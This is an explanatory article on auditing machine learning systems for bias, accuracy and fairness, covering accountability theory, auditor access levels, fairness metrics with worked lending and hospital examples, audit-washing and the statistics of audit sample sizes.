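# Transparency and accountability in auditing machine learning systems for bias, accuracy and fairness

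## What transparency, accountability and an audit mean

In machine learning, a program works out its own rules from past examples instead of using rules written by a programmer. The resulting formula, which can be very large, is called a model. It turns information about a person or a scene into a prediction. Banks, hospitals and car makers use these predictions in decisions that once relied on human judgement alone. Since about 2016, a growing number of researchers, regulators and journalists have examined models for errors and for unequal treatment of different groups. Such an examination is usually called an audit.

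In credit scoring, a model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), a law firm's report on an American online lending platform, describes three stages. A model predicts the chances of default and early repayment, a pricing engine uses the prediction to set an interest rate, and an approval engine makes an offer if the rate falls within the limits of at least one partner lender. The human operator, a person who checks or supervises a model as part of their job, is typically a model validator at the bank, who tests the model as a whole rather than each application. In medical diagnosis, a model reads a scan or a patient's record and gives the probability of a disease or raises an alert, and the operator is the clinician who decides what to do about it. In autonomous driving, several models together detect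 objects around the car, predict their movements, and choose the steering and braking. The operator is a safety driver who watches the road and takes over when the system errs, though some services run cars with nobody at the wheel. All these operators are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

### Transparency and accountability

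Transparency means that people outside the team that runs a model can get information about the model, its data, its performance and its use. Accountability means that a named party must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences.

Suppose that every January a lender publishes the share of applicants it approved in each ethnic group, and the latest figures are 80% for group A and 40% for group B. No law requires the lender to explain the gap, no regulator has to investigate it, and the lender may use the same model for another year. The lender is transparent about its approval rates but accountable to nobody for them. With the same published figures, it would be accountable if a regulator could demand an explanation, question the lender about it, and levy a fine or order a change to the model.

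The regulator's powers in this example follow the definition of accountability that Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, draws from political theory. An agent is accountable to a forum (the body entitled to judge it) when the forum can request information from the agent, discuss it with the agent, and sanction the agent. In Kun's view, there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun's historical model is clause 61 of the Magna Carta of 1215, under which the English barons elected twenty-five of their number. Any four of the twenty-five could bring an offence before the king and claim redress, backed by military force.

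The distinction between transparency and accountability is less sharp than the lender's case suggests. Kun counts publicity by interested groups among the ways to hold a developer to account, so a newspaper that prints the lender's figures and drives away customers has imposed a sanction of sorts. But this sanction is unreliable, and the lender does not have to explain itself to the newspaper.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards institute, makes accountability depend on transparency, because people cannot judge conduct they know nothing about. It adds that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair. Accountability does not require the information to be public, however. A bank examiner may read a lender's confidential model files and order a change that applicants never hear about, so the lender is accountable to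 the examiner without being transparent to anyone else.

A New York City hiring law puts employers in a position similar to the imagined lender's. Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The law does not require any particular audit result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists penalties of up to $1,500 per instance.

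### Who conducts an audit

An audit compares what a system does with stated expectations, which may come from a law, a standard or the maker's own claims. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines an audit in nearly the same way and places it within a broader accountability process. Any consequences have to come from the rest of that process.

In an internal audit, a company's own staff examine its system. In a contracted audit, the company hires another firm to examine it. In an independent audit, someone who has no contract with the company, such as a regulator, a university group or a newspaper, examines it.

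The literature has no settled names for these arrangements. If a lender pays a consultancy to test its credit model, Cen and Alur would call the consultancy an external auditor, because they keep "third-party" for people whom the company did not hire. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would call it a second-party auditor. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) would class its work as internal unless robust safeguards against conflicts of interest were in place. Raji and colleagues, however, give as an example of a third-party audit a non-profit's assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, even though Facebook itself engaged the non-profit. Readers who see the term "third-party audit" therefore have to find out who chose the auditor and who paid.

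*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of how AI components work together in a larger system and found that most had no external, independent auditor. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was supposed to be.

Independence is also of little use to an auditor without access to internal information. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to submit to outside audits of how it oversaw the security practices of other companies' apps. According to *Making Audits Meaningful*, by Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar, the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, referred in its report only to policies that Facebook had already made public.

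### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four main levels, the first three of which come from software testing. The right-hand column gives examples for a loan model.

| Level of access | What the auditor can reach | What it allows with a loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice and the model's outputs | Submit two invented applications that differ only in the postcode, and compare the decisions |
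| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability behind a decision | See that one applicant missed approval by a hair and another by a wide margin |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Trace which inputs pull a score down, and retrain the model to see what changes |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, the company's own test results | Check whether the past loans in the training data came mostly from one group |

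How much access an auditor gets tends to depend on who the auditor is. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) assigns white-box access to internal teams, grey-box access to trusted outside auditors, grey- or white-box access to regulators, and black-box access to researchers, campaigners and users. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), however, a regulator who arrives after an incident typically starts with only inputs and outputs, and gets more access only if the company that holds the model cooperates.

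Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur argue for at least black-box access, because it guarantees that what the auditor observes comes from the model being audited, whereas the same training data or method can produce many different models. They accept that black-box access will not always be enough. Casper and colleagues think it falls well short, because a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning stays biased, and a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the outputs on only the tested cases.

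An experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, suggests that the answer depends on what the auditor wants to know. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each network's size, number of queries and depth of access to the audited model. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. Access was decisive in another task, which was to catch a developer who passes off the model's response to a different input as its response to the auditor's. The first task, a fairness test, used 1,650 small classifiers, each with five input features and trained on synthetic data, which makes them quite different from a commercial credit model.

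### Accuracy, bias and fairness

Accuracy is closeness to the truth. For a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, the simplest measure is the share of decisions it gets right. Bias is a systematic skew. NIST distinguishes bias in institutions and their data, statistical bias that often comes from unrepresentative samples, and bias in the way people read a model's output. None of these requires prejudice or intent. Fairness is a judgement about whether people or groups are treated acceptably, and somebody has to choose the standard.

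An accurate model may be unfair. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a credit model that maximises a lender's profit but refuses creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of denying loans to minority neighbourhoods. Removing a measured bias does not guarantee fairness either. NIST points out that a system with balanced predictions across groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities.

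An example with invented numbers shows how much an audit's result depends on the measure used. A lender receives loan applications from 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. Group B is a protected group, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. The numbers include how many rejected applicants would have repaid, which real lenders don't know.

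| Decision and outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 720 | 360 |
| Approved, defaulted | 80 | 40 |
| Declined, would have repaid | 80 | 120 |
| Declined, would have defaulted | 120 | 480 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The standard measures are all fractions of these counts. A "positive" here is an approval, and a "true positive" is an approval of someone who repays.

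| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Approved ÷ all applicants | 800/1,000 = 80% | 400/1,000 = 40% |
| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ all applicants | 840/1,000 = 84% | 840/1,000 = 84% |
| Precision | Approved who repaid ÷ all approved | 720/800 = 90% | 360/400 = 90% |
| True positive rate | Approved who repaid ÷ all who would repay | 720/800 = 90% | 360/480 = 75% |
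| False positive rate | Approved who defaulted ÷ all who would default | 80/200 = 40% | 40/520 = 7.7% |

The model has the same accuracy and precision for both groups. In each, it is right 84% of the time, and nine in ten approved applicants repay. The lender could truthfully publish those figures and call the model fair. But both kinds of error favour group A. Among applicants who would have repaid, the model refuses 25% in group B and 10% in group A. Among those who would default, it approves about 8% in group B and 40% in group A. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) also contrasts equal accuracy with error rates in a loan example, where comparing the error rates reveals severe discrimination against women.

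*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sets out the usual names for these comparisons. Statistical parity (also called demographic parity) requires equal approval rates. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. Predictive parity requires equal precision. The invented model satisfies only predictive parity.

The adverse impact ratio is the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group, here 40% ÷ 80% = 0.50. The common benchmark of 0.80 comes from American employment rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Researchers have applied the benchmark to other fields and measures. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026)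 uses an acceptable range of 0.80 to 1.25 for the ratios of both approval rates and true positive rates. The invented model's approval ratio of 0.50 is outside that range, but its true positive ratio of 75% ÷ 90% = 0.83 is within it.

How to read the ratio also depends on which outcome the data code as positive. Many credit datasets use default rather than repayment. The same model then flags 20% of group A and 60% of group B, so the ratio becomes 3.0, and a ratio above 1 indicates a disadvantage for group B. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a ratio above 1 indicates disadvantage in the two lending datasets, while a ratio below 1 does in the law-school dataset.

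A low ratio does not settle whether the lender broke the law. Disparate impact is the legal term for unequal results from a rule that is neutral on its face, whether or not anyone intended them. Relman Colfax sets out the American test for credit, as the law stood in 2021, in three steps:

1. Does the practice put a protected group at a material disadvantage?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need, such as picking out applicants who are likely to repay?
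3. If it does, is there a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a different model that serves the same purpose with smaller gaps between groups?

Under this test, a lender acts unlawfully if it could adopt such an alternative but keeps the original model. An auditor who finds a gap as large as the one in the table therefore has a reason to look for other models.

The choice of fairness measure also affects a lender's profit. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds, analyzed a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With a single cut-off for everyone, Black borrowers who did not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian borrowers who did not default. Under the paper's assumptions about lending, a lender would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit with that single cut-off, 92.8% with equal opportunity,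 80.2% with equalized odds, and 69.8% with equal approval rates.

Outside lending, the best-known dispute over fairness measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that it had higher false positive rates for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated the same risk in every group. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a later statistical check that confirmed both claims, each on its own definition of fairness. Both can be correct when groups differ in their underlying rates, as in the loan table, where 80% of group A and 48% of group B would repay. A mathematical proof shows that a tool's results cannot be equal across such groups on all the measures at once, except in special cases.

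### The five dates

Remediation is the correction of a fault that an audit or incident has revealed, including redress for people already harmed. Five dates let us compare how quickly a bank, a hospital and a car maker remedy faults: when the fault began, when somebody detected it, when outsiders learned of it, when the organization corrected it, and when somebody confirmed that the correction worked.

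Around 2017, the formula Facebook used to rank posts in its News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". This amplified emotional content, and the company's own data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. Cen and Alur write that the company detected the problem in 2019, about two years after it began, and that a whistleblower disclosed it in 2021.

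Whether a correction seems prompt or late depends on the starting date, as an invented case with all five dates shows. A lender installs a faulty update on 10 January 2022, and the model begins to score some applicants too low. Staff notice the fault on 10 February 2024. The lender tells the public on 10 March 2025 and replaces the model on 24 March, and an outside auditor confirms the repair on 24 September. The lender can truthfully announce that it fixed the problem within two weeks of disclosure. But the fix came more than thirteen months after staff noticed the fault and over three years after it began, and applicants were losing loans throughout that time.

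The intervals also point to different weaknesses. Two years without detection suggests poor monitoring. The thirteen months of silence are a failure of transparency, since the lender knew about the fault and outsiders did not. If the lender had disclosed the fault but left the model running, it would more likely mean that nobody had the power to require a repair. The order of events can also vary. An outside researcher may detect and publish a fault in the same week, and a company may correct one quietly and disclose it later or never.

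Defects in cars and medical devices are often corrected through a recall, which is the formal correction or removal of a defective product. A software recall is often an update, so correction can follow disclosure very quickly. An update helps future patients or applicants but does not compensate people harmed by the old version, so the correction can be recorded years before redress is complete.

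## Why disclosure does not by itself make anyone answerable

Transparency directly supplies only one of the five dates, the date of disclosure. Whether a correction follows depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it. Political theorists worked on this problem long before anyone audited a machine learning model, and many writers on algorithms use the definition of accountability given by one of them, Mark Bovens.

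### Actors and forums

Kun's definition draws partly on the one in Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens was writing about the European Union, whose critics complained of accountability deficits but had no agreed way to establish one. In his definition, an actor (a person or an organisation) must justify its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it. The actor may also face consequences. Releasing information to the general public does not meet this definition, because no particular forum has to scrutinise it. Consultation before a decision does not meet it either, because actors give account after the fact.

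Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so a forum that approves of what it hears has still held the actor to account. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress. Kun's rule that there is no accountability without a sanction is stricter. Bovens also allows the consequences to come from a body other than the forum, which suits audits because auditors can seldom punish anyone themselves.

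The confidential bank examination described earlier meets this definition. A model card is a short published document on what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. It does not meet the definition if the developers who wrote it have moved on and nobody has taken over the model.

| Bovens's condition | Confidential examination that ends in an order | Model card with no responsible owner |
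|---|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | The lender and the examiner | Anyone may read the card, but nobody has to |
| An obligation | The law requires the lender to answer | The developers wrote the card by choice |
| Explanation and justification | The lender defends its use of the model | The card describes the model |
| Conduct | How the lender built, tested and used the model | Mostly the model's properties |
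| Questions | The lender must reply to the examiner | Readers may write in and hear nothing |
| Judgement | The examiner's findings | Each reader's own opinion |
| Consequences | An order to change the model | None |

The card provides transparency without accountability, and the examination does the reverse. But because the examination is secret, applicants whom the old model wrongly refused never learn of the order and cannot claim redress. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a compromise for audits of the leading AI companies, in which boards, executives and in some cases regulators get the full report and the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

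Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, accepts most of Bovens's account but thinks it fits only established relationships, where both sides agree that the actor owes an explanation. Suppose residents ask a factory which chemicals it releases into their water supply, and the company refuses to say because no law requires it to. Johnson thinks it would be wrong to conclude simply that the company is not accountable. She treats accountability as a social practice that may still be developing, and the residents' demand may help create the obligation. Even an evasive report from the company would reinforce the idea that the residents are entitled to an answer.

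Johnson uses the investigation of a bridge collapse as her model for accountability in technology. If a beam failed, investigators ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the designers specified the wrong dimensions, the builders installed it wrongly, or the operator allowed too much weight on the bridge. For each question, there is a standard to judge by and a party who must answer. Johnson finds few such standards for machine learning models, for example on how to select training data or when a model is accurate enough to use. She partly exempts banking and insurance because regulation already constrains models there.

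Johnson also insists that an algorithm cannot be the actor. It has no obligations and cannot answer questions or face consequences, so the people and organisations that design and use it must do so. Kun often describes the AI itself as the agent, but in his scheme, too, the forum questions a responsible party.

### The case against transparency as a remedy

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal. The most serious is that transparency can be disconnected from power. Exposure works by shaming, and some organisations have little to fear from shame. Data brokers, who trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness, partly because data often cannot be traced to its source once it enters their market. Loan applicants similarly have little power over credit-scoring companies, since the lender chooses the score.

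Disclosure may also fail to tell outsiders what they need to know. An organisation can bury the important page in hundreds of reams of paper. Developers change their models, so code and test results published in January may not describe the model in use by June. Even people with full access to a system may not understand it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, the company's engineers had complete access to the system but could not say precisely where the fault lay.

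A disclosure rule could deal with the buried page and the outdated results by requiring a standard format and a new report for each version of the model. The objection about power is stronger, because it would stand even if the disclosure were perfect.

In her remarks to the European Parliament, *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, boyd (2016) argued that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope". Her main example is Heartbleed, a security flaw in OpenSSL, a program that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. The flaw entered the code in 2011 and nobody identified it until 2014, although the code was public, thousands of experts worked with it, and everyone agreed on what the code was supposed to do. Publishing code therefore does not guarantee that people will find its flaws early. But without a comparison case, the example does not show that anyone would have found the flaw sooner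 if the code had been secret.

Her other arguments apply more directly to machine learning. The code of Facebook's News Feed would reveal little without the users' data, and releasing that data would violate their privacy. A forum also needs a standard to judge by, and people have not agreed on what fairness requires. For example, disclosing every number in the previous section's loan table would not settle whether the lender should equalise approval rates or true positive rates.

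Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that information has no effect without a critical audience, meaning people with the time, skill and motive to examine it. They describe the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people contested the results less once the model was open, as if openness proved its quality. Nobody measured how often people had challenged the model before, but if the developers' impression was right, transparency can reduce scrutiny.

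Expert readers have limits too. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed the British pensions model Pensim2, was well qualified to do so because it used the same type of model. Kemper and Kolkman think this also made it unlikely to question whether that type was suitable at all. One of Pensim2's own developers said in an interview that they had "no idea" how some of its parameters had originally been worked out.

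### The case for transparency

Even so, Bovens and NIST both treat openness as a prerequisite of accountability. The organisation under scrutiny usually holds the information a forum needs, so a forum with no right to that information depends on the organisation's goodwill.

Publicity may also prevent faults. Ananny and Crawford trace this idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in the 1790s that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". A lender that must publish its error rates next year has a reason to reduce them now. But people who expect to be watched may change what they report instead of what they do. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from American food labels. After the law required companies to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely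 to be penalized for declaring too much than too little.

The argument that disclosure helps people appeal decisions is harder to answer. Someone who is refused a loan by a model needs to know the reason in order to contest it. If the reason is a default that belongs to someone with a similar name, the applicant can easily prove the mistake. The EU's data protection law therefore gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Kemper and Kolkman's objection has less force here, because the applicant already has a strong motive to read the explanation. But one refusal letter cannot show that the model turns away creditworthy applicants more often in one group than in another, so a regulator or researcher needs the aggregate figures as well.

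### When disclosure leads to accountability

In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, the political scientist Jonathan Fox (2007) asks which kinds of transparency produce which kinds of accountability, rather than whether transparency produces accountability at all. He calls transparency clear when it provides reliable information about how an institution performs and who is responsible for what. He calls it opaque when the information is nominal or unreliable, or does not show what the institution does in practice. Accountability is soft when an institution has to answer for its conduct, and hard when someone can also impose sanctions or require compensation.

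On these definitions, opaque disclosure gives a forum no usable information. Clear disclosure makes soft accountability possible, because the forum knows whom to question and about what. Hard accountability requires a body with the power to impose a penalty or order redress and the will to use it, and disclosure cannot supply that power or will.

Canada first released its federal register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which cover 42 departments and agencies. The entries give facts such as each system's purpose, developer, users and data sources, but contain little about how much discretion officials keep, what training they receive, or how they handle uncertain results. A citizen can therefore learn that a department uses a system but not who could have overruled it, a result the paper calls "visibility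 without contestability". The study examined the text of the register, so its findings do not rule out accountability by other routes. For instance, a separate directive has required federal agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems since 2019.

Clear disclosure also depends on enforcement. Shen and colleagues point out that American food labels, which campaigners often cite as a model for AI, have had very little enforcement. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that the labels on 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Random checks later stopped, and between 1998 and 2008 the agency obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

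AI laws differ widely in how they enforce disclosure. A California law requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, but it names no agency to enforce the duty, and Shen and colleagues put the likely penalty at no more than $2,500 per violation. They put the maximum fine for breaking the transparency provisions of the EU's AI Act at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer in California may reason that an honest summary would invite copyright or privacy suits that cost far more than the penalty for silence. Compulsory transparency therefore depends on holding companies accountable for what they disclose.

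### Audit-washing

An audit should help with several of these problems because a skilled reader examines the evidence, but a poor audit can leave outsiders worse off than no audit. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that falsely assure people that a company complies with norms or laws. The company gets credit for work it hasn't done, and critics find it harder to be heard.

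The Fund's clearest example is Google. When the Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme, which measure the company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it several times during the assessment period, and some of those rulings suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

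Facebook's civil rights audit, which the Fund also discusses, was transparent and critical rather than falsely reassuring, but no forum had the power to make the company act on its findings. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018 from a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union and a partner at Relman Colfax. Their 89-page final report, published in 2020, called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Facebook's chief operating officer said that the company would not make every change the auditors called for.

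A weak audit standard can make audit-washing worse, even though a common standard is the usual remedy for it. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied software that American forensic laboratories use to judge whether a suspect's DNA is present in a crime scene sample. Each laboratory must test the software before using it in casework, and a standard called ASB 018 sets out how. The researchers examined five published test reports, all of which could pass as compliant but fell short of the standard's aims. For example, laboratories are meant to restrict their use of the software according to the failures they find, but they avoided describing errors as failures in the reports and set no such limits. Vague instructions to "address" or "consider" a matter allowed laboratories to comply while doing little or no testing.

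This can affect a trial. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples lay outside the range that the laboratory's own tests had established. A defendant cannot make that argument if the laboratory never set a range. Another court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the evidence. Five reports are too few to establish how common the problem is, but they show that a laboratory can satisfy this standard without meeting its purpose. Researchers have raised a similar concern about New York City's hiring-audit law.

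The risk is greater when the audited company pays the auditor, which *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes is the case for most third-party algorithmic audits. The paper also asks whether the company could have altered the evidence without detection. If so, even full access to the model would not be enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between audit and industry jobs.

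### How often disclosure leads to correction

Critics can show by argument that disclosure sometimes fails and why, but not how often. They chose Heartbleed and the 2050 Calculator to make a point, and a defender of transparency could just as easily choose successes. Kemper and Kolkman end by calling for empirical studies of the conditions in which transparency has good effects. In a later essay, *Rethinking what counts as accountability*, Fox also looks for the missing links between disclosure and accountability.

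To estimate how often disclosure leads to correction, a researcher would need a list of disclosed faults with the dates they were corrected, and a similar list of faults that organisations kept secret or reported only to a regulator. Secrecy makes the second list hard to compile. The audit literature is a poor source for either list because much of it describes audits that nobody has carried out. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* reviewed system audits and found that over 66% were concepts or proposals. Even with good records, a quick correction after disclosure would not prove that disclosure caused it, because a company may wait to announce a fault until its engineers have almost finished fixing it.

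## What an audit can prove mathematically

Some limits on audits follow from mathematics alone, so they apply equally to a regulator with full powers and a newspaper with none.

### Why fairness measures conflict

A small example shows why a model cannot give two groups equal results on every measure when their underlying rates differ. Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients for a disease. The share of patients who have the disease (the base rate, p) is 20% in the older group and 10% in the younger group. A positive here is a warning of disease. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the patients who have the disease (the true positive rate, or TPR), and half of the patients it flags have the disease (the precision, or positive predictive value, PPV).

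Of the 200 older patients with the disease, the model flags 160. Half of its flags are correct, so it must also flag 160 of the 800 healthy older patients (20%). Among the younger patients, it flags 80 of the 100 with the disease and 80 of the 900 without it (8.9%). A healthy older patient is therefore more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy younger one.

The same steps give a formula for the false positive rate (FPR) in any group of N people:

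1. The group contains pN people with the disease, so the model produces TPR × pN true positives.
2. Each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives.
3. The group contains (1 − p)N healthy people. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false positive rate.

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates can differ only if p, the proportion of people who are actual cases, differs between the groups. If p does differ, the false positive rates will too, unless the model produces no false positives or finds no cases. Apart from those exceptions, a hospital whose patient groups differ in p can equalise any two of the three measures, but the third will then differ.

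| What the hospital equalises | What still differs | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (50%) and true positive rate (80%) | False positive rate | 20% | 8.9% |
| Precision (50%) and false positive rate (8.9%) | True positive rate | 36% | 80% |
| True positive rate (80%) and false positive rate (20%) | Precision | 50% | 31% |

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this formula to explain the dispute over COMPAS. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a tool with equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups must have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The formula applies at any cut-off for "high risk" where precision is equal, which matters because critics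 of ProPublica's analysis had objected to its choice of cut-off.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) avoids the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision by dropping the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people change their behaviour in response to a decision rule, a designer can find a rule that achieves both. This might help in lending, where applicants can pay down debts, but not in medical screening, where patients cannot change whether they have the disease in response to the rule.

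An audit can also accept small gaps instead of requiring exact equality. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated how much unfairness a risk score must have in total. They assume that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, so that 30% of people with a score of 30% have the outcome. A weighted sum of the gaps between groups then equals the model's mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome falls on the groups. In the hospital, older patients make up 67% of those with the disease and 47% of those without it, so the multiplier is about 0.20.

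If a hospital halves its model's error, the total of the fairness gaps halves too. A change that leaves the error unchanged can only shift unfairness from one measure to another. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness corrections to the COMPAS data, the methods that reduced one gap tended to widen another and raised the total. However, a low total does not guarantee fairness, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

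Someone therefore has to choose a measure of fairness. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the right choice depends on what the model is for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false positive rates for decisions to detain people, since each false positive is someone detained who would not have offended. For sepsis warnings, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, would compare the share of cases missed in each group at a fixed alarm rate. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and every hour of delay leads to more deaths.

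Roy and colleagues leave the final choice to the hospital that uses the model. An auditor or regulator can then ask the hospital to defend that choice. If the hospital never states its choice, it can wait for the results and cite whichever measure looks best.

Reporting every known fairness measure does not remove the need to choose. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that passing a finite list of fairness tests never certifies a model as fair, even when base rates are equal. A typical test in the paper compares an average, such as the average score, across two groups. If the groups' data differ in any way, some average outside the list will also differ. The theorem counts any statistical difference as a possible violation, including many that would trouble nobody. Still, an auditor can honestly report only that a model passed certain tests.

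### How many people an audit needs

Most audits examine a sample, so they can miss a real gap or report one that arose by chance. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 54% of group B. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for this. With two groups of equal size and approval rates a and b, it becomes:

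people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

In the sample-size formula, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a gap between rates of 60% and 54% requires about 1,065 people per group. Even with samples of that size, one audit in five would miss the gap.

Halving the gap between two groups' selection rates roughly quadruples the sample an auditor needs to detect it, because the sample size formula divides by the square of the gap. An auditor needs about 4,230 people per group to tell 60% from 57%, but only about 270 to tell 60% from 48%, where the adverse impact ratio falls to 0.80. An audit large enough to test the four-fifths benchmark may therefore be far too small to detect a six-point gap.

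The task is harder when the protected group is small. The next table uses the same rates, 60% and 54%, but varies the protected group's share of a random sample.

| Protected group's share of the sample | Total sample needed | Members of the protected group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,130 | 1,065 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 600 |
| 5% | 11,400 | 570 |
| 1% | 54,700 | 547 |

The overlap between two groups can be much smaller than either one. If one applicant in ten belongs to an ethnic minority and one in ten is over 65, only about one in a hundred is both, assuming that age and ethnicity are unrelated. By the same formula, an auditor with data on fewer than about 540 members of the protected group cannot reach 80% power for this gap, however many other applicants the lender has. The auditor can fix this by sampling the smaller group more heavily, if it has enough members.

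Comparing error rates takes still more data because each rate is calculated from only some of the people in a group. To compare true positive rates of 60% and 54%, a hospital needs about 1,065 patients with the disease in each group. If 10% of patients have the disease, the hospital has to screen about 10,650 patients per group. In an example with income predictions, Singh and colleagues found that an audit of true positive rates needed about 1.6 times as many people as an audit of approval rates.

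Checking many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no gaps exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20, which raises the sample needed in the 60% and 54% example from about 1,065 to about 2,030 people per group.

In very small groups, even extreme results prove little. Suppose a lender refuses 40% of all applicants, including all three from some small group. Three refusals out of three would occur by chance 6.4% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, the smallest share of refusals that would count as evidence of bias. Ferrara uses the term "no-power zone" for groups too small to provide such evidence.

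A finding of "no significant gap" in a small group is therefore weak evidence that no gap exists. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports a simulation with a 15-point gap built into the data. The paper's method detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends that auditors treat a small group without a confirmed gap as unresolved and report the group's size and the smallest gap the test could have found. The auditor can then collect more data, pool similar groups, or examine how the developer built the model.

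All these figures depend on the auditor knowing who belongs to which group. Many lenders do not record race, so analysts estimate it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) studied credit card data in *Unpacking the Black Box*. They estimated race and ethnicity from people's names, then updated the estimates with census data on where those people lived. American regulators use similar methods.

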